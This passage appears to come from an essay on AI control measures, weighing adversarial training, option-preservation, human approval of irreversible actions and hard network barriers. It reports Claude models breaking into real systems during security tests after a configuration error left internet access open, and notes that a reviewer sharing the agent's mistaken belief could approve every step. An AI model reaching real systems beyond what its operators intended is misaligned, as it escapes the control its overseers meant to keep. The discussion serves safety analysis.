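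The other rules depend on shorter lists. Christiano's adversary has to invent the right situation, and Turner and colleagues' agent has to foresee that it will lose options. A rule requiring approval for irreversible actions is the least exposed to the objection, because it needs only a list of those actions, not a list of the ways they could go wrong. It can still fail if the reviewer shares the agent's mistake. When Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, their instructions had described a simulation without internet access. A reviewer who believed that description might have approved every step.

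A barrier that cut off the internet would have prevented those break-ins regardless of what anyone believed, but a configuration error had left the connection open. That kind of error is much easier to find than a one-in-a-million failure, because an open connection works nearly every time someone tries it.
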